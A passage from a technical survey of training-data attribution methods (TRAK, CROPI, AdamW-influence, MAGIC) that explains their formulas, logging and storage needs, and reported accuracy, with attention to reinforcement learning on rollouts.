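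TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, needs more of the training data and usually more models. It approximates the network as a linear model near its final weights and compresses every training example's gradient with a random projection. If $\phi$ is the target's compressed gradient and the rows of $\Phi$ are those of the training examples, the scores from one model are

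$$\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q.$$

Here $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian, and $Q$ gives more weight to examples the model still gets wrong. TRAK averages these terms over several models, each trained on a random subset of the dataset. A version that takes less compute uses several checkpoints from one run instead.

| Method | Weights | Data for the curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Classical influence function | Final | A random sample of training examples |
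| EK-FAC | Final | A sample of training texts, with next tokens drawn from the model |
| TRAK | Several models, or several checkpoints | The compressed gradient of every training example |

The extra models improve the predictions. Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of a dataset and measured how well each method predicted the ranking of the results. On QNLI, a language task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK with ten models reached a rank correlation of 0.416, compared with 0.114 for influence functions and 0.077 for TracIn. The comparison somewhat disadvantages influence functions, which were computed using only the last layer after calculations with more layers failed.

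### Applying the formula to rollouts

In reinforcement learning, it isn't obvious which loss to differentiate. PPO's loss compares the current policy with the one before the update, so each round has a new loss as well as new rollouts. The final weights don't minimise the sum of these losses and may not minimise even the last one.

Suppose we compute a saved rollout's gradient at the final checkpoint anyway. One of its tokens had a positive advantage, and its probability has risen from 0.2 when the model generated it to 0.6 now. The probability ratio is 3, far above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, so the clipped loss gives the token no gradient. Tokens that training reinforced strongly could therefore score zero. If we remove the clipping, the token's gradient gets three times the weight it had at sampling. If we instead use the advantage times the log-probability, the weight stays the same. All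 three losses have the same gradient at sampling, but they give different scores at the end of the run.

Expected reward looks like a better objective, since it can stay fixed if the grader and the mix of prompts do. But its training examples are prompts, whose gradients come from fresh rollouts, so it can't be used to score an individual saved rollout. As with TracInCP, a prompt gets no credit at a checkpoint where the model always solves it. TracInCP can still credit that prompt at earlier checkpoints, but an influence function uses only the final one.

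The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) applies to reinforcement learning better than the classical derivation of influence functions does, because it doesn't require the final weights to minimise any training loss. We can measure changes in the model's predictions with ordinary cross-entropy and apply a small push against one rollout. This estimates how sensitive the finished model is to that rollout. We learn little from it about how the rollout affected a much earlier policy, or about the later rollouts that policy generated.

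It also still needs a sample of the contexts that the run trained on. The prompt list can't provide one if a filter rejected many of the prompts and nobody recorded which. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The easy ones produce curvature of 1 along one weight, the hard ones produce curvature of 1 along a second weight, and the filter dropped every easy prompt. The damping is 0.1, and the target has slope 1 along both weights. Rollout A has a gradient of 1 along the first weight, and rollout B has a gradient of 3 along the second.

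| Curvature sample | Curvature along the two weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt list | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 / 0.6 = 1.7 | 3 / 0.6 = 5.0 |
| Prompts actually used | 0, 1 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 3 / 1.1 = 2.7 |

The wrong sample reverses the ranking. In a real model, easy and hard prompts would share much more of their curvature, so the error would usually be smaller, but it would still affect every score, including those of rollouts that the run saved perfectly. The scores depend on which prompts reached an update and how often, but still not on the order in which they were used.

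TRAK's retraining is also difficult to apply here, because each new model trained on a random half of the prompt list generates its own rollouts. Retraining can therefore estimate how much a prompt tends to matter, but not the effect of a particular rollout from the original run, since that rollout appears in none of the new runs. Using checkpoints from the original run avoids this problem but requires saving them.

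### CROPI: choosing prompts from old rollouts

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROPI, a method that uses influence scores to choose training prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a rule checks the final answer. CROPI draws on the theory of influence functions but leaves out the Hessian, so its score is closer to a single TracInCP term.

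Scoring a prompt properly would mean generating new rollouts with the current policy, which is expensive. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, one batch of rollouts took about 320 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for computing the gradients. CROPI avoids this cost as follows:

1. Before training, the base model generates several rollouts for every prompt, and the grader scores them.
2. At the current checkpoint, CROPI computes each prompt's gradient from these old rollouts. It weights each token by its advantage and by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the base model, without clipping.
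3. It keeps a random 1% of the gradient's entries and compresses them with a random projection.
4. It does the same for a small validation set and ranks the training prompts by cosine similarity to the validation gradient, combining the ranks if there are several validation sets.
5. It trains on the top 10% of prompts with GRPO, generating fresh rollouts, for 100 or 200 steps. Then it scores all the prompts again.

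This requires the base model's rollouts with their rewards and token probabilities, and the current checkpoint. It does not require a usage record, optimizer state, or any rollouts from training.

Zhu and colleagues tested CROPI on three models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, with up to 47,000 maths problems. The table shows the smaller Qwen2.5 model's average accuracy after 1,000 steps on GSM8K and MATH, the two test sets that supplied its validation examples. (The reported accuracies exclude those examples.)

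| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 64.24% |
| *DAPO*'s filtering | 66.09% |
| Random 10% in each phase | 68.04% |
| Influence scores, computed once at the start | 68.70% |
| Prompts closest to a 50% pass rate | 69.07% |
| Prompts with mixed results | 69.26% |
| All prompts | 69.42% |
| CROPI | 70.26% |

CROPI finished less than a point ahead of training on all the prompts, but it needed 2.66 times fewer steps. It reached 70% accuracy 2.17 times faster in wall-clock time, including the time spent on scoring. The comparison with random selection is the most relevant to attribution. Both runs used a tenth of the prompts in each phase, so CROPI's 2.2-point lead suggests that the scores contain information about which prompts will help.

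CROPI's results are much weaker evidence about what past rollouts caused, mainly because the scored rollouts are not the ones that trained the model. Even at step 800, CROPI scores a prompt using rollouts that the base model generated before step 1. If those rollouts were all correct or all incorrect, their advantages are zero and the prompt gets no score. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this left only about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts to score. A prompt that the base model always failed could have been very useful to a later policy, but we can't measure that from the base model's rollouts.

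Zhu and colleagues checked the substitution of old rollouts for fresh ones at step 200, on 50 problems that both the base model and the current one solved only sometimes. For 40 of them, the gradients from old and fresh rollouts had a cosine similarity above 0.6. They then used each set of gradients to find the problems most similar to each problem. The two top-10% lists, each five problems long, overlapped by only 28.8%. The check also favoured the substitution, because it left out every problem for which the old rollouts had no gradient.

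A selection method can tolerate such errors because it picks thousands of prompts at once and only has to choose better than chance on average. It also gets new scores a few hundred steps later. Someone investigating one odd answer wants to know whether a specific rollout contributed to it, and an error in that rollout's score doesn't average out. The experiments also compared whole training runs, and none removed a single prompt or rollout to see whether the predicted change occurred.

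Cosine similarity is also a problem for attributing past updates because it discards the gradient's length. Zhu and colleagues discarded it deliberately so that response length and pass rate wouldn't bias the selection. But if two rollouts have gradients that point the same way and one gradient is a hundred times longer, both rollouts get the same score, even though under plain SGD the longer gradient would have moved the weights a hundred times as far.

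## AdamW-influence: why the optimizer's state has to be saved

If one update had lacked one example, the weights after that update would have been slightly different, and so would every later update. TracIn scores the example's effect at that step and ignores its effect on later updates. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced SGD-influence, which tracks the difference to the end of a run trained with plain SGD. AdamW-influence, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2026, does the same for AdamW. It needs the batch that held the example, every later batch, and both of the optimizer's running averages at every step.

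### Carrying one removal forward under SGD

Suppose we remove one use of $z$, at step $s$, and keep every other minibatch as it was. Right after that step, the altered weights differ from the real ones by $\delta_s=\eta_s\nabla\ell(\theta_{s-1},z)$, which is the push from $z$ undone. At the next step both runs use the same batch, but they compute its gradient at slightly different weights. If $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $B_t$ at $\theta_{t-1}$, the two gradients differ by about $H_t\delta_{t-1}$, so

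$$\delta_t\approx\delta_{t-1}-\eta_tH_t\delta_{t-1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_{t-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeating this up to the last step $T$ gives an estimate of the single-use effect:

$$\Delta_s(z)\approx\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top(I-\eta_TH_T)\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\;\eta_s\nabla\ell(\theta_{s-1},z).$$

Where a later batch's loss curves upwards, its factor usually shrinks the difference, because the batch pulls both runs towards the same place. Take the earlier toy run, with two identical examples and a learning rate of 0.5. Removing the first copy shifts the weight by −0.5 right after its step. The second copy's factor is $1-0.5\times1=0.5$, so the shift is −0.25 by the end of the run. Removing the second copy also shifts the weight by −0.25. The two copies therefore get equal scores, as they should, whereas TracIn gave the first copy four times as much credit. (Both scores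 are 0.063 instead of the true 0.094, because the slope of the test loss changes over such a large shift.)

If the second batch were missing from the log and we left out its factor, the first copy's shift would stay at −0.5 and its score would double. In general, a gap in the log affects the scores of all earlier uses but not later ones.

Hara and colleagues store the batch's example indices, the learning rate and the weights at every step. After training, they work backwards from $\nabla f(\theta_T)$, applying one factor per step and taking a dot product with the gradient of each example in that step's batch. One backward sweep scores every use of every example, but each new target needs its own sweep.

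The paper tested this by retraining small models once for each of 200 training examples. For logistic regression, the estimated and true rankings agreed closely, with Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For a network with two layers of eight units, tau was between 0.45 and 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for influence functions.

They also tried saving only the last epoch, which worked about as well for picking harmful images to delete from MNIST and CIFAR-10. That shortcut suits datasets where every example appears in the last epoch. A rollout from early in a reinforcement-learning run may never appear again, and if it doesn't, a log of the final stretch can't be used to score it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides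 training into a few segments, treats gradients, curvature and Adam's scaling as steady within each, and estimates an example's average effect without tracing the exact steps that used it.

### What Adam changes

Under SGD, each example contributes its own share of the step, but this isn't true of Adam. Suppose a model has a single weight, and the first batch of the run holds two examples with gradients 3 and 1, which sum to 4. After Adam's bias correction, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 4, so the weight moves by $\eta$. Removing the first example takes away three quarters of the gradient, but $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are then both 1, so the weight still moves by $\eta$.

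But removing the example changes the running averages. With the default settings, $m$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and $v$ from 0.016 to 0.001. The weights are still equal in both runs, so the next batch has the same gradient in each. If that gradient is 1, the real run moves by $0.83\eta$ and the altered run by $\eta$. So the example's only effect over these two steps was to shrink the second one, which didn't use it. Removing the example leaves the weight $0.17\eta$ lower, whereas the SGD formula predicts about $3\eta$ higher.

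Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, measured this kind of delay. In simple quadratic problems, they disturbed the weights, $m$ or $v$ separately and found that the effect on the weights peaked after about 6 steps for the weights, 16 for $m$ and 26 for $v$. They also altered single minibatch gradients in two small image networks and ranked the alterations by their largest effect on a test loss over the next 12 steps. Predictions that carried the weights, $m$ and $v$ forward had correlations of 0.89 and 0.76 with the true rankings, compared with 0.55 and 0.57 for the exact effect after one step. These experiments altered the gradient of a whole batch, so they support the mechanism but don't show how well it works for a single example.

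### The recurrence

AdamW-influence carries three differences forward: $\delta\theta$ for the weights, $\delta m$ for the first moment and $\delta v$ for the second. Write $g_t$ for the batch gradient and $g_{s,z}$ for the removed example's contribution to it. With all products taken weight by weight, the removal at step $s$ changes the moments by

$$\delta m_s=-(1-\beta_1)\,g_{s,z},\qquad \delta v_s\approx-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\,g_{s,z}.$$

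The $2g_s$ is there because $v$ averages squared gradients, and the slope of $g^2$ is $2g$. At later steps the batch is the same in both runs, so its gradient changes only because the weights have changed, by $\delta g_t\approx H_t\,\delta\theta_{t-1}$. The moments then follow

$$\delta m_t=\beta_1\,\delta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,\delta g_t,\qquad \delta v_t\approx\beta_2\,\delta v_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\delta g_t.$$

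From step $s$ onwards, the weights follow

$$\delta\theta_t\approx(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t\left[\frac{\delta\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}-\frac{\hat m_t\,\delta\hat v_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and the hats mark the same early-step correction as before. The first term in the brackets is the change in momentum, and the second is the change in how strongly Adam scales the step.

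In the one-weight example, the two terms correctly cancel at the first step. At the second step, they predict that the altered weight ends up $0.10\eta$ lower, while the true difference is $0.17\eta$. The sign is right, but the predicted size is too small because removing three quarters of a gradient is a big change for a first-order formula.

Running this forward separately for every example would take far too long. Deng and colleagues go backwards through the run once, computing a matrix that converts a difference in weights and moments at any step into a difference in the final weights. They avoid second derivatives by replacing each $H_t$ with the average outer product of the gradients in that batch (an outer product is a table of the products of every pair of a gradient's entries). Wang, Song and colleagues had already used this approximation to speed up SGD-influence. The method estimates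 how much each use of each example changed the final weights. The score is the dot product of that change with $\nabla f(\theta_T)$, so the target can be chosen after training.

| Input | What the recurrence uses it for | Could one recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Every batch, with each example's gradient | The push to remove, and the curvature at later steps | By recomputing, from the data and the weights at that step |
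| $m_t$ and $v_t$ at every step | How changes in the gradient and moments move each weight | From the preceding gradients, or by rerunning |
| Learning rate at every step | The size of each update | From the schedule |
| $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, weight decay and $\epsilon$ | How fast old gradients and old weights fade, and the scaling | From the run's settings |

The list has to include the moments, because a checkpoint of the weights alone doesn't determine them. Two runs can have the same weights and different moments, as in the one-weight example after its first step. Rebuilding $m$ takes the gradients from a few dozen earlier steps, but $v$ decays so slowly that rebuilding it takes the gradients from several thousand. The list leaves out the intermediate weights because the gradients already depend on them.

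*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that solves this by recording what it needs during training, while the optimizer state is still in memory. The paper also points out that the batch gradient can be computed exactly from AdamW's moments before and after an update. For the first moment, the formula is $g_t=(m_t-\beta_1m_{t-1})/(1-\beta_1)$. This gives the gradient for the whole batch but not each example's contribution.

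*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects training data by comparing each candidate's Adam update with the target's gradient. Because it chooses data for a future run, it can take Adam's moments from a short warm-up run. Explaining a finished run requires the moments from that run, and outsiders rarely have them. *Bergson* (2026), another attribution library, warns that releases such as Llama and Qwen lack even the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can follow training step by step only for their own fine-tuning.

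### How well it predicts real removals

Deng and colleagues tested the method against retraining. They removed one use of a training example, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in loss on held-out examples. They did this for 50 randomly chosen examples in each language-model run and 200 in each MNIST run. The table shows Spearman correlations between the estimated and true effects, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship.

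| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Small MNIST network | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small MNIST network | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row and roughly doubled the correlation for the language models. A correlation of 0.842 is high enough to pick out influential examples with some confidence, but the ranking is almost useless for judging a single example at 0.205, even though the formula matches the optimizer and the log is complete. The runs were also very short, with 48 updates for GPT-2, 64 for Llama and 78 for the MNIST network.

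When the model was trained with SGD instead, the ranking of the two methods reversed. On the small MNIST network at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. So the gain from AdamW-influence comes from matching the optimizer used in training. *OptiSelect* (2026) extends this to other optimizers, each of which needs its own correction. A log that records the optimizer's state but not its type and settings would therefore be hard to use.

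Liu and colleagues ran follow-up tests on a larger model, OLMo-3-7B. AdamW-influence had a correlation of 0.633 with the results of real removals, compared with 0.402 for EK-FAC influence functions, which use only the final weights. The saved records therefore seem worth having, although this run had only 16 updates.

### Three kinds of error

Deng and colleagues sort the errors by where they come from:

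- Configuration-level error arises when the formula doesn't match the training procedure. It may assume the wrong optimizer, batches, data order or learning rates.
- Algorithm-level error comes from the approximations, mainly the first-order one at each step.
- System-level error comes from rounding and from GPU operations that don't give exactly the same result each time. It affects retraining too, so a better formula can't remove it. In these tests it was small.

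According to the AdamW-influence paper, batch composition, curriculum and learning rates are easy to match by replaying the recorded training log, but the optimizer is the hard part of the configuration.

That is fair for their experiments, where the training examples are stored in a file and the log only has to record the order in which they were used. But it assumes a log that many reinforcement-learning runs may not have. To replay a GRPO update, we need the rollouts that survived the filter, their advantages and their sampling log-probabilities. If the log lists only the prompts drawn, we don't know $B_t$, and correcting for AdamW doesn't fix the resulting error, which affects both the scores of rollouts in that batch and the factor applied to every earlier rollout.

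Even with a perfect log, the algorithm-level error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. At each step the recurrence treats the update as a straight-line function of the difference between the two runs, and drops the terms that depend on its square. For weight $i$, the dropped part has a size of roughly

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta\theta\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\delta\theta]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right).$$

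The first term appears because the curvature changes as the weights move, which also happens under SGD. The second is specific to Adam-type optimizers and comes from the squared gradients in $v$. A larger learning rate increases both terms and usually makes $\delta\theta$ larger too. Every remaining step adds another such error, so an example used early in training accumulates more of these errors than one used near the end.

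The GPT-2 results show both effects. With 512 training texts of 256 tokens each (48 updates), the correlation was 0.810 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.672 at 0.0001. Doubling the number of texts, and with it the number of updates, barely changed the correlation at the lower learning rate (0.785) but cut it to 0.327 at the higher one.

Estimates for the last few steps can be good even when the average is low. On MNIST, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of the run, even at a learning rate of 0.001. Deng and colleagues also used the sum of the dropped terms to predict which individual scores would be wrong. This sum can be computed without retraining, and it had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the estimated weights. It could help auditors identify which scores to distrust.

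They found the same trade-off when they used the scores to choose training data. At each step, they estimated how much each candidate example would help $K$ steps later and kept the best ones. For the small MNIST network, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but also adds error, which eventually outweighs the benefit.

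### The cache, and how masking shrinks it

For a model with $p$ weights and a batch of $b$ examples, AdamW-influence caches $bp+3p$ numbers per step. These are the $b$ separate gradients, the batch gradient and the two moments. For 1 billion weights, a batch of 8 and 4 bytes per number, that is

$$(8+3)\times10^9\times4\text{ bytes}=44\text{ GB per step},$$

or 44 terabytes for 1,000 updates. The two moments account for only 8 GB of the 44. Most of the rest is per-example gradients, and those grow with the batch. *DAPO*'s updates use 512 rollouts each, which would take about 2 terabytes per update for a model of this size. Saving the weights and both moments takes 12 GB per step, but then someone has to recompute each rollout's gradient from its saved tokens, advantage and sampling log-probabilities. (The next method, MAGIC, goes further and recomputes the run.)

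The matrix in the backward pass is even larger, with $3p^2$ entries, or 12 exabytes for 1 billion weights. TRAK and CROPI compress gradients with a random projection, which replaces each gradient with a smaller set of random mixtures of its entries. This compression doesn't work for AdamW, because Adam divides each weight's update by its own $\sqrt{\hat v}$. If a projection stores only the sum of two weights' gradients, those gradients can no longer be scaled separately.

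Deng and colleagues therefore use random masking. They pick a random subset of the weights, keep only those entries of every gradient and moment, and run the same recurrence on them. The subset has to stay the same for the whole run. One small subset gives noisy scores, so for the language models they repeat the calculation with ten subsets and average the results.

For a sense of scale, take a 1.5-billion-weight model with 196 linear layers. Ten masks of 8,192 weights per layer keep about 1% of the weights, and at a batch size of 8 the cache shrinks from about 66 GB to 0.7 GB per step. Masking costs some accuracy. In the follow-up tests on GPT-2, ten masks of 512 weights per layer gave a correlation of 0.680, ten of 8,192 gave 0.762, and using all the weights gave 0.845. The unmasked version ran out of GPU memory on the 1.5-billion-weight model. (It avoids the giant matrix by carrying each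 target's gradient backwards instead, as Hara and colleagues did, so its cost grows with the number of targets.)

### Reinforcement learning is untested

Deng and colleagues tested only supervised classification and language modelling and left reinforcement learning to future work. The *dattri-LLM* library can record gradients from a standard GRPO trainer without changes to the training code, but its developers didn't check the resulting scores against the effects of actually removing training data.

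Recording gradients during training would remove the need to decide afterwards which loss to differentiate for each rollout, a problem for influence functions, because the recorded gradient already reflects the rollout's advantage, its probability ratio and any clipping. The score then estimates the effect of removing that rollout's contribution while holding fixed the advantages of the rest of its group and every later rollout, which wouldn't all stay fixed in a real rerun.

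The curvature approximation may also be unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because it averages outer products and so can never give negative curvature. That is reasonable for ordinary language-model training. But in its simplest form, the loss on a rollout with a negative advantage is the ordinary loss multiplied by a negative number, which turns upward curvature into downward curvature. The approximation would then shrink differences between the two runs in directions where the real update enlarges them. This could matter quite a lot because failed rollouts are common in GRPO batches, and the supervised tests couldn't have revealed the problem.

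## MAGIC: recomputing the run instead of storing it

AdamW-influence caches gradients and moments for every step of the run. Anyone who can repeat the run exactly can recompute these values when needed instead of storing them. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) bases an attribution method on this idea. The method needs very little storage, but its few inputs have to be exactly right. It predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly in its first tests, but much less well in later tests on longer runs.

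### Training as one long function

Give each training example $z$ a weight $w_z$ that multiplies its loss wherever it appears. In ordinary training every weight is 1, and setting a weight to 0 removes the example. If the seeds, the data order and everything else stay fixed, the final value of the target depends only on these weights, so we can write it as $F(w)=f(\mathcal A(w))$. MAGIC computes the slope of $F$ with respect to each weight and uses it to predict a removal:

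$$\Delta_{\text{run}}(z)\approx-\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_z}\bigg|_{w=1}.$$

For a group of examples, we add up the predictions.

To find the slopes, MAGIC goes through the run backwards. Let $s_t=(\theta_t,m_t,v_t)$ be the complete state after step $t$, and $h_t$ the update that turns $s_{t-1}$ into $s_t$. If $a_t$ is the gradient of the target with respect to $s_t$, then

$$a_T=\nabla f(s_T),\qquad a_{t-1}=a_t\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_{t-1}},\qquad \nabla F(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

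The middle formula carries the gradient back by one step, and the sum adds up the contributions of each step's examples. Automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for taking gradients, computes both products without writing out the matrices. Each term of the sum belongs to one step, so the same calculation also gives the effect of using an example at that step alone.

Under plain SGD, $\partial h_t/\partial s_{t-1}$ is $I-\eta_tH_t$, and MAGIC gives the same result as SGD-influence. Under AdamW, MAGIC differs from AdamW-influence because it uses each batch's real curvature, which can be negative. Using the real curvature should suit reinforcement learning better.

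Only the slope is exact, though Ilyas and Engstrom call the result exact. In the toy run with two identical examples, MAGIC's estimate for removing one copy is a third too low, as is SGD-influence's. For removing both, MAGIC predicts that the final loss rises by 0.125, but the actual rise is 0.469. A straight-line prediction gets less accurate as the change to the data grows.

### REPLAY: 30 states instead of 1,000

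The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, but training produces them forwards. Undoing the updates one by one doesn't work, because even plain SGD isn't reversible in general. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm called REPLAY that saves a few states and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest. For a run of 1,000 steps, it could work like this:

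1. Run the training from the start and save the state every 100 steps, which gives 10 states.
2. Rerun the last 100 steps and save the state every 10 steps, which gives 10 more.
3. Rerun the last 10 steps, keep all 10 states, and take the gradient back through them. Then delete them.
4. Repeat step 3 for the previous 10 steps, and so on. When the block of 100 is finished, move to the block before it.

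REPLAY never holds more than 30 states here. The coarse, medium and fine passes each cover the whole run once, so it computes about 3,000 forward steps, plus the 1,000 backward steps. If it splits every stretch into $k$ parts, it holds about $k\log_kT$ states and computes about $T\log_kT$ forward steps.

| Scheme for 1,000 steps | States held at once | Forward steps |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 1,000 | 1,000 |
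| Save every other state | 500 | 1,500 |
| REPLAY, $k=10$ | 30 | 3,000 |
| REPLAY, $k=2$ | about 20 | about 10,000 |

Each state of the 4-billion-weight model discussed earlier takes up about 40 gigabytes, so 30 states take up 1.2 terabytes instead of 40 terabytes. These states are temporary, and only the first state from the original run has to be kept.

Ilyas and Engstrom say that, in practice, each target takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The total is small for one odd answer from a small fine-tuning run but very large for hundreds of answers from a large run.

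### What has to be exactly right

A rerun needs the same initial weights, the same examples in the same order, the same random seeds, the same code and settings, and arithmetic that rounds the same way. If it starts partway through, it also needs the full optimizer state. One training run in *MathaMAGICal* hit a time limit at step 88,788 and resumed deterministically from its saved weights, optimizer state, position in the data and random-number state.

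Comparing the recomputed final weights with the saved ones shows whether the replay worked. If they differ, MAGIC still produces scores, but for a different run, and those scores can be very different from the original run's. In *MathaMAGICal*, short runs trained on the same blocks of text but with different batch sizes, optimizers or damping gave block rankings that were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). A rounding error in the replay is a much smaller change than a new optimizer, but its effect can grow over thousands of steps.

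A missing batch is also a bigger problem for MAGIC than for AdamW-influence, where it affects only the scores of earlier examples. MAGIC's replay can't continue past the missing batch, but if the run saved a full checkpoint after it, we can start from there and score everything that came later. Without such a checkpoint, one lost batch near the start could make the whole run impossible to recompute. Occasional full checkpoints are therefore worth keeping, even though REPLAY can in theory do without them.

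The last requirement is that the training procedure be smooth, which better records can't ensure. Smooth means roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles its effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often isn't smooth, and that the slopes often come out infinite. Adam's square root is one cause, because the slope of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which grows without bound as $v$ approaches zero. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore divide by $\sqrt{v+\epsilon_{\text{root}}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-6}$, the root's slope can't exceed 500.

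This constant changes the training itself, so developers have to decide whether to use it before training starts. If $\sqrt v$ is 0.0001 for some weight, ordinary Adam divides by 0.0001, but the smoothed version divides by about 0.001, so the weight moves about a tenth as far. In one short test in *MathaMAGICal*, the scores were not finite until the constant was added, and then they closely matched the results of retraining.

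Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training can be enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but those first steps are then left unattributed. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model, so it may get the same smoothness without leaving any of its own steps out. However, PPO's clipping abruptly switches off a token's gradient when its probability ratio crosses the limit, and jumps like this are incompatible with smoothness.

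### Accuracy on short runs

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seeds and data order, and compared the predicted and actual losses on each test example. They report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses across subsets.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Its scores for a fine-tuned GPT-2 were also close to 1. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as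 expected from the toy run.

The comparison is slightly unfair to TRAK, which aims to predict the average over many training runs rather than the outcome of one. But someone who wants to know why a particular model behaves as it does needs predictions about the single run that produced it. The tests also removed many examples at once (500 images for CIFAR-10), so they don't directly measure how accurate the predictions are for removing a single example.

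### Many targets at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to attribute many answers. The backward pass is linear in the target's gradient, so feeding in a weighted sum of 500 targets' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. One pass is therefore enough for a question about the average of 500 answers.

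To get separate scores, Chen and colleagues run the backward pass on a limited number of mixtures and approximate each target's scores by the closest combination of the results. Finding that combination takes one more forward pass per mixture. They tested this on ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on 2,048 short-story excerpts, retraining 300 models for each removal rate. The table gives the LDS for 500 targets with 1% of the data removed, using SPELL, the version designed to predict removals.

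| Backward passes | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Using a tenth of the passes keeps less than 40% of the full score. That may be enough for surveying many answers, and it beats running MAGIC on 50 of the targets and extrapolating to the rest (0.22 and 0.27). For one suspicious answer, a full pass is better.

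The other version, MAGE, minimises the total error in the scores themselves. With 100 passes on ResNet-9, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was lower (0.34 against 0.45). MAGE gives priority to targets with large scores, while SPELL weights all targets equally, so a low overall error doesn't mean that the scores are good for each answer.

### Long runs overflow

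*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic problems. The target was the loss on arithmetic problems that combined operations in an order the model had never seen. Each score covered a block of 512 tokens.

Over a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-weight model, the backward gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a value that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after roughly 20,000 steps. About 45% of the blocks had no finite score. Capping the backward gradient made all the scores finite but not accurate. Their LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, statistically no better than chance. Raising $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ to $10^{-4}$ or more didn't help either, because the model failed to learn arithmetic at all.

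Short stretches worked much better. Each test continued training from a saved checkpoint and attributed only the new updates.

| Model size | Updates | Blocks per update | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

These stretches were not taken from the original run, though. The larger model had trained with 64 blocks per update, but its test stretches used 512. For the smaller model, a stretch with 64 blocks per update had an LDS of only 0.08, but it also contained more updates, so we can't say which change lowered the score. Either way, the good results don't show that MAGIC would work on 100 ordinary updates from the middle of the original run.

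The limit would be tight for reinforcement learning. At *DAPO*'s 16 updates per round of sampling, 100 updates cover only about six rounds.

Results were more stable for types of data than for individual blocks. Across runs, worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When retrained without any of the worked examples, the larger model got 0 of 200 answers right, compared with 148 when retrained without the same number of random blocks. Scores grouped by type may therefore be more useful for planning the next training run than a ranking of single examples.

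### Replaying stored rollouts

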